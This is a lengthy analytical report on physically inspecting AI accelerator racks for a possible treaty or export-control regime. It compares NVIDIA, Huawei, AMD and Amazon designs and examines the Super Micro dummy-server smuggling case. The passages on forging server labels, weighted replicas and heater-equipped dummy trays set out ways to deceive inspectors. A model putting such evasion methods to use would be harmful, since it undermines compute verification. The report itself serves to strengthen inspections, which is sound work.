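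All of this depends on the service rules. In NVIDIA's demonstration, its own staff removed the board from a tray on a table, with no rack and no coolant to contain. If server makers restrict access to the new processor boards as tightly as Lenovo does with the GB300's, an inspector will still have to ask for the entire tray. The new hardware makes a less restrictive rule possible, and an inspectorate could ask for one before large numbers of these racks are in use.

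### Taking out a switch tray while the rack runs

In the GB200 and GB300 racks, removing a switch tray affects all 72 accelerators, so the operator has good reason to object. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks can keep running when one is removed. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a technical article by Aubrey, an NVIDIA marketing director, describes the switch trays as hot-swappable, meaning that a technician can remove and replace one while the system is on. According to the article, the rack can reroute traffic around the missing switches "without draining the rack or interrupting active workloads". Draining here means moving the computing jobs elsewhere, not removing coolant.

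The network's layout makes the rerouting plausible. Each of the nine switch trays has four switch chips, and every accelerator connects to all 36. With one tray missing, each accelerator loses four of its 36 paths, or about 11% of its bandwidth to the other accelerators, but can still reach all of them through the other 32. The proportion lost is the same in the GB200 rack, but in Vera Rubin NVIDIA has added the ability to reroute without stopping a running job.

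An inspector could use this to examine all nine switch trays in a rack, one after another, while the operator's work continues a little more slowly. These trays are worth checking because they carry all the traffic between accelerators. A device inside one could copy that traffic, or send it outside the rack to get around a limit on how many accelerators work together.

A single cold plate covers the switch board, so with the tray's cover off, an inspector sees the plate, the management module, the cable between them and whatever is around the edges. That is enough to notice an extra card or an unexpected socket. Seeing the switch chips requires removing the plate, which is a repair job rather than a quick inspection. As with compute trays, putting a spare tray in the slot would give the inspector more time.

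Operators can use the same feature to swap a switch tray between inspections without stopping any work. According to Aubrey, the switch trays report on their links in detail, so a removal should leave a gap in those reports. But the operator controls the reports. A numbered seal across the front of each switch tray would be simpler to check, and each rack would need only nine.

NVIDIA made these claims before customers had the racks, and its examples concern maintenance, which the operator schedules. An inspection would probably happen at a less convenient time. An agreement that relies on the feature could reasonably first require a demonstration on the operator's own rack, under load.

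Removing a compute tray still interrupts a job that uses the whole rack, just as it would in a GB300 rack. The tray takes with it four accelerators and whatever part of a model is in their memory, and rerouting traffic can't restore them. The launch statements about missing trays, including the one by NVIDIA's Dion Harris that CRN Asia quotes, all concern switch trays, whose traffic other switches can carry.

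NVIDIA also advertises health tests that run on the accelerators without taking the rack offline. These might shorten the testing after a compute tray goes back in, but they don't make removing the tray less disruptive.

### Easier to compare, harder to see into

A Vera Rubin compute tray has so few cables that an inspector would have reason to suspect a third. An added cable is harder to notice in the GB200 and GB300 trays. According to Chu and colleagues, those trays have several kinds of internal cable from different suppliers, and workers easily damage the cables during assembly. An inspector opening one of those trays has to decide whether each cable belongs there, and could break one while looking.

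The modules are also more uniform. Large cloud companies rearranged the front half of the GB300 tray, so even trays that no one had tampered with could look quite different from one company to another. NVIDIA now fixes the size and shape of every module and allows substitutes in only three positions. The processor boards, midplane and network modules should therefore look the same in most data centers, and an inspector could carry a reference module to compare with the installed one. Chu and colleagues name only two main suppliers of the processor boards, Wistron and Foxconn, so an inspectorate would have few sources for a trustworthy reference.

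*Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reports that NVIDIA contributed key Vera Rubin rack and compute tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. An inspector could also use these public drawings to check dimensions, connectors and the position of each module without relying on the operator's documents. The inspector can't use mechanical drawings to confirm what a chip does or which firmware it runs.

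The three positions that customers may change include the ones that matter most for additions. One holds the BlueField-4, a complete computer with a 64-core processor, 128 gigabytes of memory, its own drive and an 800-gigabit network connection. In NVIDIA's design it can also control the tray's eight other network chips. Chu and colleagues expect most large cloud companies to replace it with their own module. The inspector would then have to get the reference for that position from the operator under inspection, and an undeclared function could pass as a normal variation between companies.

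The wiring is also harder to trace. An inspector can follow a cable in a GB300 tray from one end to the other, but in a Vera Rubin tray the connections between modules run through layers inside the midplane. A midplane with an extra connection could look identical to a normal one. Making such a board would take a specialist factory, because the signals need high-grade materials to travel that far, so a smuggler probably couldn't get one made but a determined state might.

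The bigger loss for an inspector comes from the cold plates, which block the view of the boards. In a GB300 tray, liquid removes about 85% of the heat and fans remove the rest, so parts of the boards are exposed to the air and visible. In a Vera Rubin tray, liquid removes all the heat. One cold plate covers an entire processor board, including the accelerators, the host processor, the memory and the power converters. Another covers the network chips, drive and socket housings on each network module. These modules are stacked in pairs, so the upper one hides the lower one.

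At level 2, an inspector can confirm that a Vera Rubin tray has the right number of modules and that nothing is loose between them. In a GB300 tray, the same step also shows much of what is on the boards. Sliding out a Vera Rubin processor board partly makes up for this reduced view by showing the board's edges, connectors and perhaps its underside, but an extra chip under the plate would stay hidden.

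In the new design, removing the cold plate is the step that leaves the least room for error. A layer of indium-based liquid metal sits between the plate and the lid of each accelerator package. It carries heat better than the pads and grease in Lenovo's procedure for the GB200 NVL4, but it corrodes copper, so both surfaces that touch it have a thin layer of gold.

A technician who lifts the plate has to clean off the liquid metal without scratching the gold, apply the right amount of new metal and keep it from spreading. Liquid metal conducts electricity, so a stray drop on the board could cause a short circuit. If the gold is scratched, the resulting corrosion may take a while to show. A Rubin accelerator can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for a GB300, which leaves less thermal margin if the plate is badly seated.

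The board factory is equipped for this work and a data center generally isn't, so an operator would have a strong case for refusing level 3 on site. The two sides could instead agree to write off any board whose plate is removed, with a fixed price for replacing it, or to send the board to a facility they both accept. In either case, an inspector will be able to examine only a few boards this way.

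An operator who wants to hide something under a plate after delivery faces the same difficulty. Reopening thousands of boards, adding a part to each and resealing them without damage would be slow and require unusual skills. Adding the part at the board factory, before the plates are attached, would be much easier. For Vera Rubin, an inspector worried about hidden parts might learn more from watching boards at the factory than from opening them later in a data center.

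### Kyber: upright sleds and equipment on both sides

The GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks share a design that NVIDIA calls Oberon. The company has shown a different rack, Kyber, for Rubin Ultra, a later and larger version of the Rubin accelerator. Kyber's compute trays are narrow sleds that stand upright, which NVIDIA compares to "books on a shelf". Behind them, a large circuit board called a midplane replaces the cable cartridges, and the switches plug into its other side from the back of the rack.

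The design has changed since NVIDIA first displayed it. Lockwood, who examined the show models at NVIDIA's conferences, describes a 2025 prototype with 72 sleds in four groups of 18. The 2026 model has 36 sleds in two groups, each sled with four accelerators and two host processors, for 144 accelerators in total. A very large switch unit at the back spans both groups and connects their midplanes. Lockwood guesses that a full rack would have six of these units.

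The product names have also changed, which could easily make a declaration confusing. Kyber is now called the NVL144, which was the name of the 72-accelerator Vera Rubin rack until December 2025. In 2025, "NVL576" meant a Kyber rack with 144 packages of four pieces of silicon each. It now means eight Oberon racks joined by optical links, with 576 packages in total.

Kyber should be about as easy to count from the front as an NVL72. The inspector counts sleds and multiplies by four. The network sockets are still on the front of each sled. Looking inside is harder because the broad side of an upright sled faces the next sled, so a technician couldn't open it on its rails like a GB300 tray. Even a level 2 check would mean taking the sled out and laying it on a table or lift.

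The back would change more. Switch units fill much of the space there and hide the midplane from the rear, while the sleds hide it from the front, so someone has to remove equipment from one side or the other to examine it. The switch units would be accessible from the rear aisle. If Lockwood's guess of six units is right, removing one would cut the bandwidth between accelerators by about a sixth, assuming Kyber can keep running with a unit missing, as NVIDIA says Vera Rubin can.

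Every removal also risks damaging the connectors. Lockwood estimated that the 2025 prototype had more than 87,000 pins for its accelerator network and worried about bending them. While a bent pin on a sled affects only that sled, one on the midplane could mean replacing a board that serves 18 sleds. An operator might therefore accept far fewer inspections of this rack than of an NVL72.

Inspectors may not see a Kyber rack for some time. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed a SemiAnalysis report that problems making the midplane had delayed the rack. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, covers the same report and describes the midplane as 78 layers thick, made by pressing three 26-layer boards together. NVIDIA denied the delay and said its plans were unchanged, according to Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*.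 A few days later, Huang promised large deliveries of Vera Rubin but did not address the reported Kyber delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had dropped a stopgap design that would have placed two Oberon racks back to back and joined them with copper. The design would have been very hard to inspect because each rack would have blocked the view of the other's rear. Cloud companies objected to the odd layout and the burden of operating it, presumably in part because their technicians, like inspectors, need to get behind a rack. SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make up for the missing Kyber sales with more Oberon racks, including a version for Rubin Ultra.

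## Huawei, AMD and Amazon racks compared

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover Chinese accelerators too, and Huawei's large systems would probably be the main ones to inspect. The American companies AMD and Amazon now build racks with much the same layout as NVIDIA's NVL72. Huawei, AMD and Amazon publish how many accelerators their systems contain, but very little about how a technician reaches one.

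### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: one machine in 16 racks

The CloudMatrix 384 has 384 accelerators, which Huawei calls NPUs (neural-network processing units). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes 12 compute racks and four communication racks that hold only switches. The compute racks contain 48 nodes with eight accelerators each, so each rack has four nodes and 32 accelerators. An inspector who assumed that all 16 racks held 32 accelerators would expect 512 and wrongly conclude that 128 were missing.

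Huawei's names and units could also cause confusion. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Inside Huawei Atlas 900A3 SuperPoD (CM384) Supernode Wiring Scheme* treats the CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD as the same system, so records could list one machine under either name. Each accelerator package contains two pieces of silicon. The technical paper counts the package as one NPU, but *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, a page in Huawei's software documentation, counts two processors in each of a node's eight modules. An honest operator could therefore declare either 384 or 768 accelerators for the same racks, an ambiguity similar to that of NVIDIA's old NVL144 name. Huawei (2025) said in September 2025 that it had already shipped more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 systems that year.

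Huawei connects its accelerators with optical fiber, where NVIDIA's NVL72 uses copper inside closed cartridges. Each Huawei accelerator has 14 transceivers, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), so the whole system has about 5,400. The fibers have to run from the compute racks to the communication racks, so an inspector can in principle trace the fast network without opening anything, but one extra fiber among thousands would be easy to miss. Fiber also reaches much further than copper, so an undeclared rack on the same network could be in another room.

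The switches offer a partial check against that. Each switch chip in the communication racks has 48 ports and connects once to each of the 48 nodes, so a complete system has no free port for a 49th node. To connect one at full speed, an operator would have to add switches or disconnect a declared node, and an inspector who knows the layout can look for either change.

Other fibers legitimately leave the system. One network links the accelerators to other CloudMatrix systems, and another links each node to the rest of the data center through Huawei's Qingtian network card. If an agreement capped outside traffic, the inspector would need a port map to tell these networks apart.

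The paper's hardware description covers the chips and networks but not the cooling, the coolant connectors or how a node comes out of the rack. It is unclear, then, whether the other 376 accelerators can keep working while a technician removes one node.

### Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD

The newer Atlas 950 is much denser. Huawei lists 64 accelerators and 16 host processors in a cabinet that draws about 100 kilowatts and weighs 1,700 kilograms. The cabinet is 60 centimeters wide, like an NVL72, and 1.4 meters deep.

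Huawei said at the launch that its "floating" blind-mate coolant connector ensures zero leaks. "Floating" presumably means that the connector has some sideways play, so its two halves line up as a module slides in. If it works like the connectors in an NVL72, a technician could remove a module without draining the whole loop, but Huawei's specifications include no removal procedure.

Huawei also described an "orthogonal" layout that uses no cables for electrical connections. In a typical orthogonal design, compute boards and switch boards meet at right angles and plug directly into each other. A GB300 compute tray is only 77 centimeters deep, so a 1.4-meter-deep cabinet may well have equipment on both sides. The connections in the middle would then be as hard to see as those in NVIDIA's Kyber.

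The specifications don't give the number of accelerators in each removable module. The cabinet has four accelerators for every host processor, so a module could plausibly hold four, eight or more. An inspector who found an empty slot wouldn't know how many accelerators were missing.

Huawei's own descriptions of the Atlas 950 also differ. At the launch, Huawei called it fully liquid-cooled and said it could connect up to 8,192 accelerators, but the product specifications list liquid and air cooling and a maximum of 1,024. The descriptions may refer to different versions, or the product may have changed. Techzine reported the 8,192 figure when Huawei brought the system to Europe, and described a full installation of 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets.

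The difference in cooling affects what an inspector can see, because the cold plates in a fully liquid-cooled module could hide as much as those in a Vera Rubin tray do.

Huawei says the optical links between cabinets have backup paths and recover automatically from faults. These features would help if a fiber failed during an inspection, but they don't establish that a technician can remove a whole module while the others keep running.

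Huawei publishes far more about software than about repairs. Its *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025), which covers software for the network connecting the accelerators, has a license that lets anyone copy and adapt it. Huawei also writes hardware guides, and a website that collects manuals has a copy of its *Atlas 900 PoD Quick Start Guide* (2023), for an earlier system. A comparable public guide for the CloudMatrix 384 or Atlas 950 is hard to find, although Huawei's customers may have one.

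### AMD's Helios: more room, heavier trays

AMD's Helios rack has the same number of accelerators as an NVL72 but is twice as wide. AMD lists 18 compute trays with four accelerators and one host processor each, plus six switch trays. The rack is 120 centimeters wide and follows Open Rack Wide, a standard that Meta introduced through the Open Compute Project.

AMD says the extra width spreads the weight over more floor and makes servicing easier. Wccftech described images from 2025 in which the equipment sits in a central bay with service space along both sides. If the production racks keep that space, an inspector might see hoses and cables that a narrower rack would hide. A wider tray can also fit more parts side by side, so fewer need to be stacked.

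The drawback is weight. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* puts a compute tray at 170 pounds (77 kilograms), more than two and a half times as much as a GB300 tray. Inserting it takes 265 pounds of force, roughly the weight of 120 kilograms. A switch tray takes 690 pounds of force, because a single push has to engage the bus bar, the coolant connectors and many data contacts. The trays presumably have levers for this, but an inspector should still expect to need a lift to remove a tray fully and a technician who knows how to align it. Pushing carelessly with that much force could damage connectors in the rack as well as on the tray.

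With the cover off, the inspector will probably see mostly cold plates, since liquid cools almost everything in the rack. According to ServeTheHome, a compute tray also holds 16 memory modules, five slots for storage drives, a separate network processor and the cards that connect the accelerators to other racks. Customers can choose two or three of those cards per accelerator, so a legitimate tray has eight or 12, and a full rack has 144 or 216. Some versions have slots for other companies' cards. To find an undeclared network card, an inspector would first have to know which configuration the operator bought.

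From the front, the rack looks fairly familiar. TechRadar described a display model with a management switch and power shelves at the top and compute trays below. The four cable cartridges that connect the accelerators are hidden behind the trays. According to ServeTheHome, the rack also contains many small management devices that monitor its power, cooling and temperature. Without a parts list, an inspector could easily mistake one of these devices for a later addition, or overlook a device that had been added.

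AMD designed Helios to keep running when parts fail. Every accelerator connects to all 12 switch chips, two in each switch tray, so if one tray fails, work can continue over the other five, according to ServeTheHome. The accelerators would lose about a sixth of their bandwidth to each other, compared with a ninth in Vera Rubin. An operator can also divide the rack into isolated partitions. If a compute tray fails, the jobs in its partition stop and must restart from a saved copy, while the other partitions keep running.

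AMD describes failures rather than inspections, but the same design should let an operator isolate a tray before handing it over for inspection. AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* says a technician can replace a tray without reconnecting cables. It doesn't say how long the job takes or whether the tray can rest on its rails while someone opens it.

Helios is a reference design, which AMD shares with other companies so they can build and sell their own versions. Large cloud companies can adapt it further, and Meta has already shown a version with different power and network equipment. A public AMD service manual for Helios is hard to find, and even a complete one might not match the rack being inspected. The manual from the company that built that rack would be more useful.

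### Amazon's Trainium3 UltraServer: a machine that changes in use

Amazon designs the Trainium3 accelerator and rents it to customers through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). An UltraServer is a group of these accelerators that work as one machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* lists two versions of the UltraServer. Gen1 has 64 accelerators in four servers of 16, and Gen2 has 144 in 36 servers of four.

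AWS describes how the accelerators connect but not how to service them. Most public information about the physical racks comes from *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). It describes Gen2 as a liquid-cooled system that occupies two racks, each with 18 compute trays and 10 switch trays. A Gen2 "server" is therefore one tray with four accelerators.

In Gen1, which is air-cooled, each tray has only two accelerators, and the host processors are in separate trays. A "server" of 16 accelerators must therefore span eight trays, so an inspector needs to know the version to convert a declared number of servers into trays. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 accelerators delivered in 2026 to be in Gen1 racks, where an inspector would have no coolant to deal with.

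In Gen2, cables run from sockets at the front of the compute trays to the neighboring rack and carry traffic directly between the accelerators. These cables are legitimate, but a connection like this would look suspicious on a GB300 rack. An inspector has to check that each cable ends at the declared partner rack, not a third rack. Because the two racks can run a single job, removing one compute tray could interrupt work on all 144 accelerators. It is not known whether a technician can remove a tray without shutting down anything else.

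The design may better tolerate the removal of a switch tray. Each accelerator has 80 data lanes to the switch trays in its own rack, and 16 of them are spares. If the lanes are spread evenly over Gen2's 10 switch trays, removing one tray disconnects eight lanes from each accelerator, which the spares can cover. Patel and colleagues say the spare lanes will "potentially" allow technicians to replace switch trays without first moving all the work off the rack. They are more definite about some Gen1 racks, which will have a fifth switch tray for this purpose. An inspector shouldn't assume that Gen2 works the same way until Amazon confirms or demonstrates it.

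Amazon also plans to replace switches as better ones become available. Patel and colleagues describe three generations of switch tray for the same racks, and a backup design in case the first switch chip is in short supply. An ordinary upgrade would therefore require removing any seal on the switch tray. The inspector would need to attend the upgrade or examine the new tray afterwards, because photographs of the old tray would no longer be a valid reference.

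Even trays of the same generation can differ inside. To connect the four accelerators on a Gen2 board, Amazon can use eight small switch chips, four medium ones or two large ones, depending on which are cheapest at the time. It may later remove some of the chips that strengthen signals on the board. An inspector comparing two genuine trays could therefore find a different number of chips on each, and could not tell from appearance alone whether the difference had a legitimate cause.

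Amazon's next generation, Trainium4, could be easier to compare with other companies' equipment. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, it will fit NVIDIA's MGX rack format, with the same general arrangement of power and cooling as NVIDIA's own systems. Inspectors could then use some of the same tools and training for both, though they would still need separate references for the trays' contents.

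### The four systems side by side

The table covers the liquid-cooled version of Trainium3. "None found" leaves open the possibility that a manual exists, for example behind a customer login.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 | Helios | Trainium3 Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per rack | 32 in a compute rack | 64 in a compute cabinet | 72 | 72, with racks in pairs |
| Accelerators per tray | 8 per node | Unknown | 4 | 4 |
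| Cooling | Unknown | Liquid and air in current specifications | Liquid | Liquid for the main chips, air for the rest |
| Coolant connectors | Unknown | Blind-mate | Blind-mate | Unknown |
| Links between accelerators | Fiber to communication racks | No cables for electrical links; fiber between cabinets | Copper cartridges behind the trays | Copper at the back; cables to the partner rack |
| View from the front | Unknown | Unknown | Tray fronts, power shelves, management switch | Tray fronts and cables to the partner rack |
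| View from the back | Unknown | Unknown | Probably manifolds, bus bar and cartridge cases | Probably bus bar and copper wiring |
| Can the rest run without one compute tray? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, outside that tray's partition, by AMD's account | Unknown |
| Can the rest run without one switch tray? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, with less bandwidth, by AMD's account | Possibly |
| Public service manual | None found | None found | None found | Unknown |

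### Why a missing manual is an obstacle

An inspector can't recognize an added part without knowing what belongs in the tray. Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* includes procedures for parts as small as a security module and a set of management cables. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar board in a Lenovo tray can reasonably start by checking this list of replaceable parts. For a Huawei or Amazon tray, the inspector would have to ask the operator, even though the operator may have added the board.

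Without a manual, the inspector also can't tell what access is reasonable to request. For the GB300, an inspector can check Lenovo's instructions to see whether a technician can open a tray while it is still full of coolant. The operator of an Atlas 950 could say that opening a module requires shutting down and draining the whole cabinet. That might be true, but an inspector with no documentation would have to accept the claim or dispute it without evidence.

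Lockwood had to work out the layout of Amazon's earlier Trainium2 racks from photographs, zooming in on the port labels. The words "left" and "right" suggested that each tray held two accelerators. Lockwood also noticed that a photographed tray didn't quite match Amazon's diagram of the system. An inspector who found such a mismatch on site would have to decide whether the diagram was simplified or someone had changed the tray.

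Comparing many trays from the same site would help an inspector find isolated changes, because an altered tray would differ from the others. It wouldn't help if the maker or operator had made the same change to every tray. Amazon both makes and operates its racks, so any official reference for them would come from Amazon.

Inspectors might be able to buy a Huawei system to use as a reference. Huawei is offering the Atlas 950 in Europe and has said it will open its hardware, including accelerator modules and liquid-cooled servers, to partners. An inspectorate could take a unit apart and record what it found. A determined government could still arrange for domestic units to differ from exported ones, but inspectors could ask the operator to explain each difference. Amazon rents out computing time on Trainium3, so customers don't get a tray to take apart.

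An agreement could instead require each side to hand over service manuals, board drawings and a sample tray for every declared model. The companies would probably want limits on who could read the documents, which could help competitors or attackers. The exchange might still be fairly balanced, since China would have to supply documents for Huawei's racks and the United States for Amazon's.

A maker that writes a manual for an inspection can list an undeclared part as standard equipment. This is harder to do with a manual that many customers were already using before anyone agreed to inspections, so inspectors would benefit from collecting the documents that exist now.

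## The Super Micro case: dummy servers prepared for an inspector

In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set out thousands of non-working servers in Southeast Asia so that inspectors would count them in place of real ones already sent to China. The alleged deception was much cruder than hiding an undeclared part inside a real tray. The servers were in storage, so inspectors could check them without stopping a running machine.

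### What prosecutors allege and what one defendant has admitted

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, names three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of a US server manufacturer. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the company is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

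Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers allegedly went from US assembly lines to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, while the US Attorney's Office says that servers worth at least $510 million reached China during a few weeks in April and May 2025. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the servers contained NVIDIA H100, H200 and B200 accelerators.

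The first of two audiences for the alleged dummies was Super Micro's own compliance team, which audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space for its purchases. According to a CNN story carried by KION, Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was off-site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. If that is right, even a crude dummy would have passed, because the auditor did not see it in person.

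The US Commerce Department was also due to inspect Company-1's purchases in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummy servers beforehand, removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, attached them to the boxes and the dummies, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The US Attorney's Office describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the inspector's conclusion, so the case isn't proof that a government inspector was fooled.

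Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. Sun changed his plea in October 2026, admitting obstruction of justice and conspiring to evade export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, as ServerNews reported in *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). The original indictment did not include the obstruction count.

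Liaw still denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial is due in March 2027. The court postponed it after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded company documents (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, but the charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

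### What an export-control inspection involves

The December visit was an end-use check, the Commerce Department's standard way of following up on exported goods. The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which includes powers to inspect controlled items and to conduct "prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications". Prelicense inspections take place before the department approves an export, and post-shipment verifications take place after delivery.

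US officers have no police powers in another country, so a check abroad depends on consent. The Commerce Department's enforcement agency, BIS, notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with the US embassy. If a company refuses, BIS can examine its future license applications more closely or place it on a restricted list, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*.

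The notice gives a dishonest company time to prepare. The company may also learn from it which shipment the officer is coming to see, and therefore which serial numbers to put on display.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes these checks in detail. The audit concerns goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus, but the same agency and officers handle AI servers. Before a visit, a specialist in the United States tries to obtain the export license, shipping papers, an invoice, and a description or picture of the product. An export control officer then visits the buyer, checks whether the goods are there and being used as permitted, and collects evidence such as photographs. The officer recommends a rating of favorable, unfavorable, or unverified, which means the officer couldn't get in or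 couldn't establish what had happened to the goods.

The auditors don't mention anyone opening or powering on equipment, and they found that BIS had no detailed written procedures for end-use checks. An officer can presumably ask a company to open a box or switch on a server, but this probably isn't routine. BIS has agreed to write better guidance. The auditors' recommendations for that guidance are about choosing shipments, keeping records and following up on violations, so it may not cover how to inspect a server.

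Officers also have little time. BIS recorded 2,988 checks in the two years to September 2023, when it had 11 export control officers abroad. If those officers had done all the checks, each would have completed about 136 a year, or more than one every two working days, and that time also had to cover travel and reports. Agents from the United States did some of the checks, so the officers' actual workload was a little lower. Congress has since funded more officers.

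The supervisor who decides the final rating often has less evidence than the officer collected. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that specialists had left supporting records out of the agency's main system for 111 of them. The missing records sometimes included photographs, in which someone who knew what a server should look like might notice a problem.

BIS defends the program by pointing out that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating. That is reasonable evidence that officers find problems, but it doesn't measure how many they miss, because a company that fooled them with dummy servers would receive a favorable rating.

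### Which check would have exposed the dummies

Prosecutors say the dummies were non-working physical replicas and that the real servers were already gone. If so, the inspector could probably have detected the substitution by trying to power on any one server.

Reading the labels could easily have failed to expose the dummies. Warm air softens the adhesive, so someone can peel a sticker off in one piece and put it on something else. The prosecutors' statement doesn't make clear whether the stickers came from the real servers. If they did, every number would have matched the export file, and checking all of them would have revealed no more than checking ten. A label that tears when peeled would make this harder, but a forger could still print a copy.

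Counting servers has the same weakness, because each dummy adds one to the total. The count might have looked especially convincing here, since whoever staged the dummies knew how many servers Company-1 had bought.

An inspector could have made better use of the server count by comparing it with the available electricity. Suppose a server with eight accelerators costs $300,000 and draws 10 kilowatts. Then $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, which would need more than 80 megawatts before cooling. A data center of that size is hard to overlook, and the inspector could have asked to visit the buildings named in the leases. Company-1 could have answered that construction was late and the servers were in storage. Honest buyers have such delays too, but that answer would have been a good reason to examine the stored servers more carefully.

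Weighing the servers might have exposed the dummies. A real server of this type is full of heat sinks, fans and power supplies, so an empty metal case would be much too light. The inspector would need only a scale and the published weight, and could leave the packaging intact. But the prosecutors' statement doesn't describe what was inside the dummies, and a forger who expected a scale could cheaply add steel plates.

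Opening the cover would probably have exposed an empty or weighted case immediately. It would be less reliable against a replica containing scrap circuit boards and real heat sinks, because heat sinks also hide the chips in a genuine server. To spot such a replica, the inspector would need a reference photograph and some idea of what to look for.

Powering on a large AI server takes more preparation because it needs a suitable electrical supply. A warehouse may not have one, so the inspector might need to take a few servers to a building that does. Even then, a careful forger could put a cheap computer inside the case and program it to display the expected startup screen and a list of eight accelerators. Running a demanding calculation would expose the fake, because the cheap computer couldn't finish in time.

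A signed identity report would be stronger still. A dummy has no key to sign with, and a recorded reply would fail if each reply had to include a new random number from the inspector. The inspector would first have to disconnect the server from outside networks, or the real accelerators in China could supply the signatures. The server must be running for this check too, but once it is, the check adds little work.

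An inspector could combine these checks by weighing a larger group of boxes, opening a few, and powering on one or two to get a signed report. The inspector has to choose the boxes on the spot, because a better-prepared smuggler would keep a few real servers near the door.

### How far this applies to liquid-cooled racks

A complete fake of a running NVL72 would be much harder to build than a dummy server in a box. It would have to draw about 120 kilowatts, warm the coolant by the right amount and respond on the management network. Electric heaters could imitate the power draw and heat, but they couldn't run a calculation the inspector chose or sign a report from 72 accelerators.

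Some racks and trays at a site won't be running, though, because new racks arrive in crates and operators may keep spare trays. A spare tray on a shelf presents the same problem as Company-1's boxes, since the inspector sees only a metal case with a label. The simplest rule would be to treat stored equipment as unverified until someone has run it. For spares, the inspector could pick one and ask a technician to install it in a working rack. The technician would have to fill it with coolant first, and the operator would lose one slot for a while.

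Replacing one compute tray in a running rack with a dummy would be a more promising way to cheat. From the aisle, the inspector would still see 18 trays. The rack's power use would fall by about a twentieth, but ordinary changes in workload could hide the drop, and a small heater could make up the difference. An operator who did this in 1,000 racks could remove 4,000 accelerators, enough to fill 55 racks.

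Signed reports would still reveal this if the inspector asks for one from each of the 72 accelerators in every rack. A sample of ten accelerators per rack would often miss a single dummy tray. The inspector would also have to make sure that the missing accelerators aren't replying from another location, which is harder in a running data center than in a warehouse because a working rack needs its network connections.

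The methods that expose a dummy are much less useful when someone has altered a genuine tray. Suppose an operator swaps one network card for another with an undeclared function. The tray still starts normally, its accelerators sign correctly and its labels are real. A difference of a few grams in a 29-kilogram tray would be hard to notice. The inspector would have to open the cover and recognize the card, which a cold plate might hide. Such a swap may not matter much to export officers, but it would matter under a treaty that limits how racks connect to each other.

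A government trying to hide accelerators from a rival could also afford better fakes than smugglers, who have to keep their costs well below their profit. Even smugglers could spend $3,000 on a replica of each $300,000 server and add only 1% to the server's cost, and a government could spend far more. An inspectorate therefore shouldn't assume that pressing the power button will expose future dummies.

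An auditor's absence is a problem with any hardware. An operator could send a genuine video of a real rack that it had moved the day before. Inspectors have to be in the room and choose the tray themselves, and someone other than the operator should pay their expenses.

Some of the most detailed evidence prosecutors have described came from surveillance cameras that recorded people preparing the dummy servers before the inspection. Scher and Thiergart want treaty inspectors to install cameras to catch chips leaving, and those cameras could also record dummies coming in.

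## Asking the rack to identify itself: inventories, attestation and fingerprints

A running rack can respond to queries over a network cable, which the dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have done. Nobody has to pull out a tray, so these checks stay at level 0. The strength of the evidence depends on its source. An operator can edit a parts list in minutes, but forging an accelerator's signature requires a key stored in its silicon.

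### Inventories from the management controllers

In a DGX GB200 rack, each compute tray has three management controllers, its own and one on each of its two BlueField cards. Each switch tray has one more, which brings the rack's total to 63. NVIDIA connects them to a management network through switches in the rack. An inspector with a laptop and a password from the operator could read parts lists, serial numbers, firmware versions and temperatures from every controller while the accelerators keep running.

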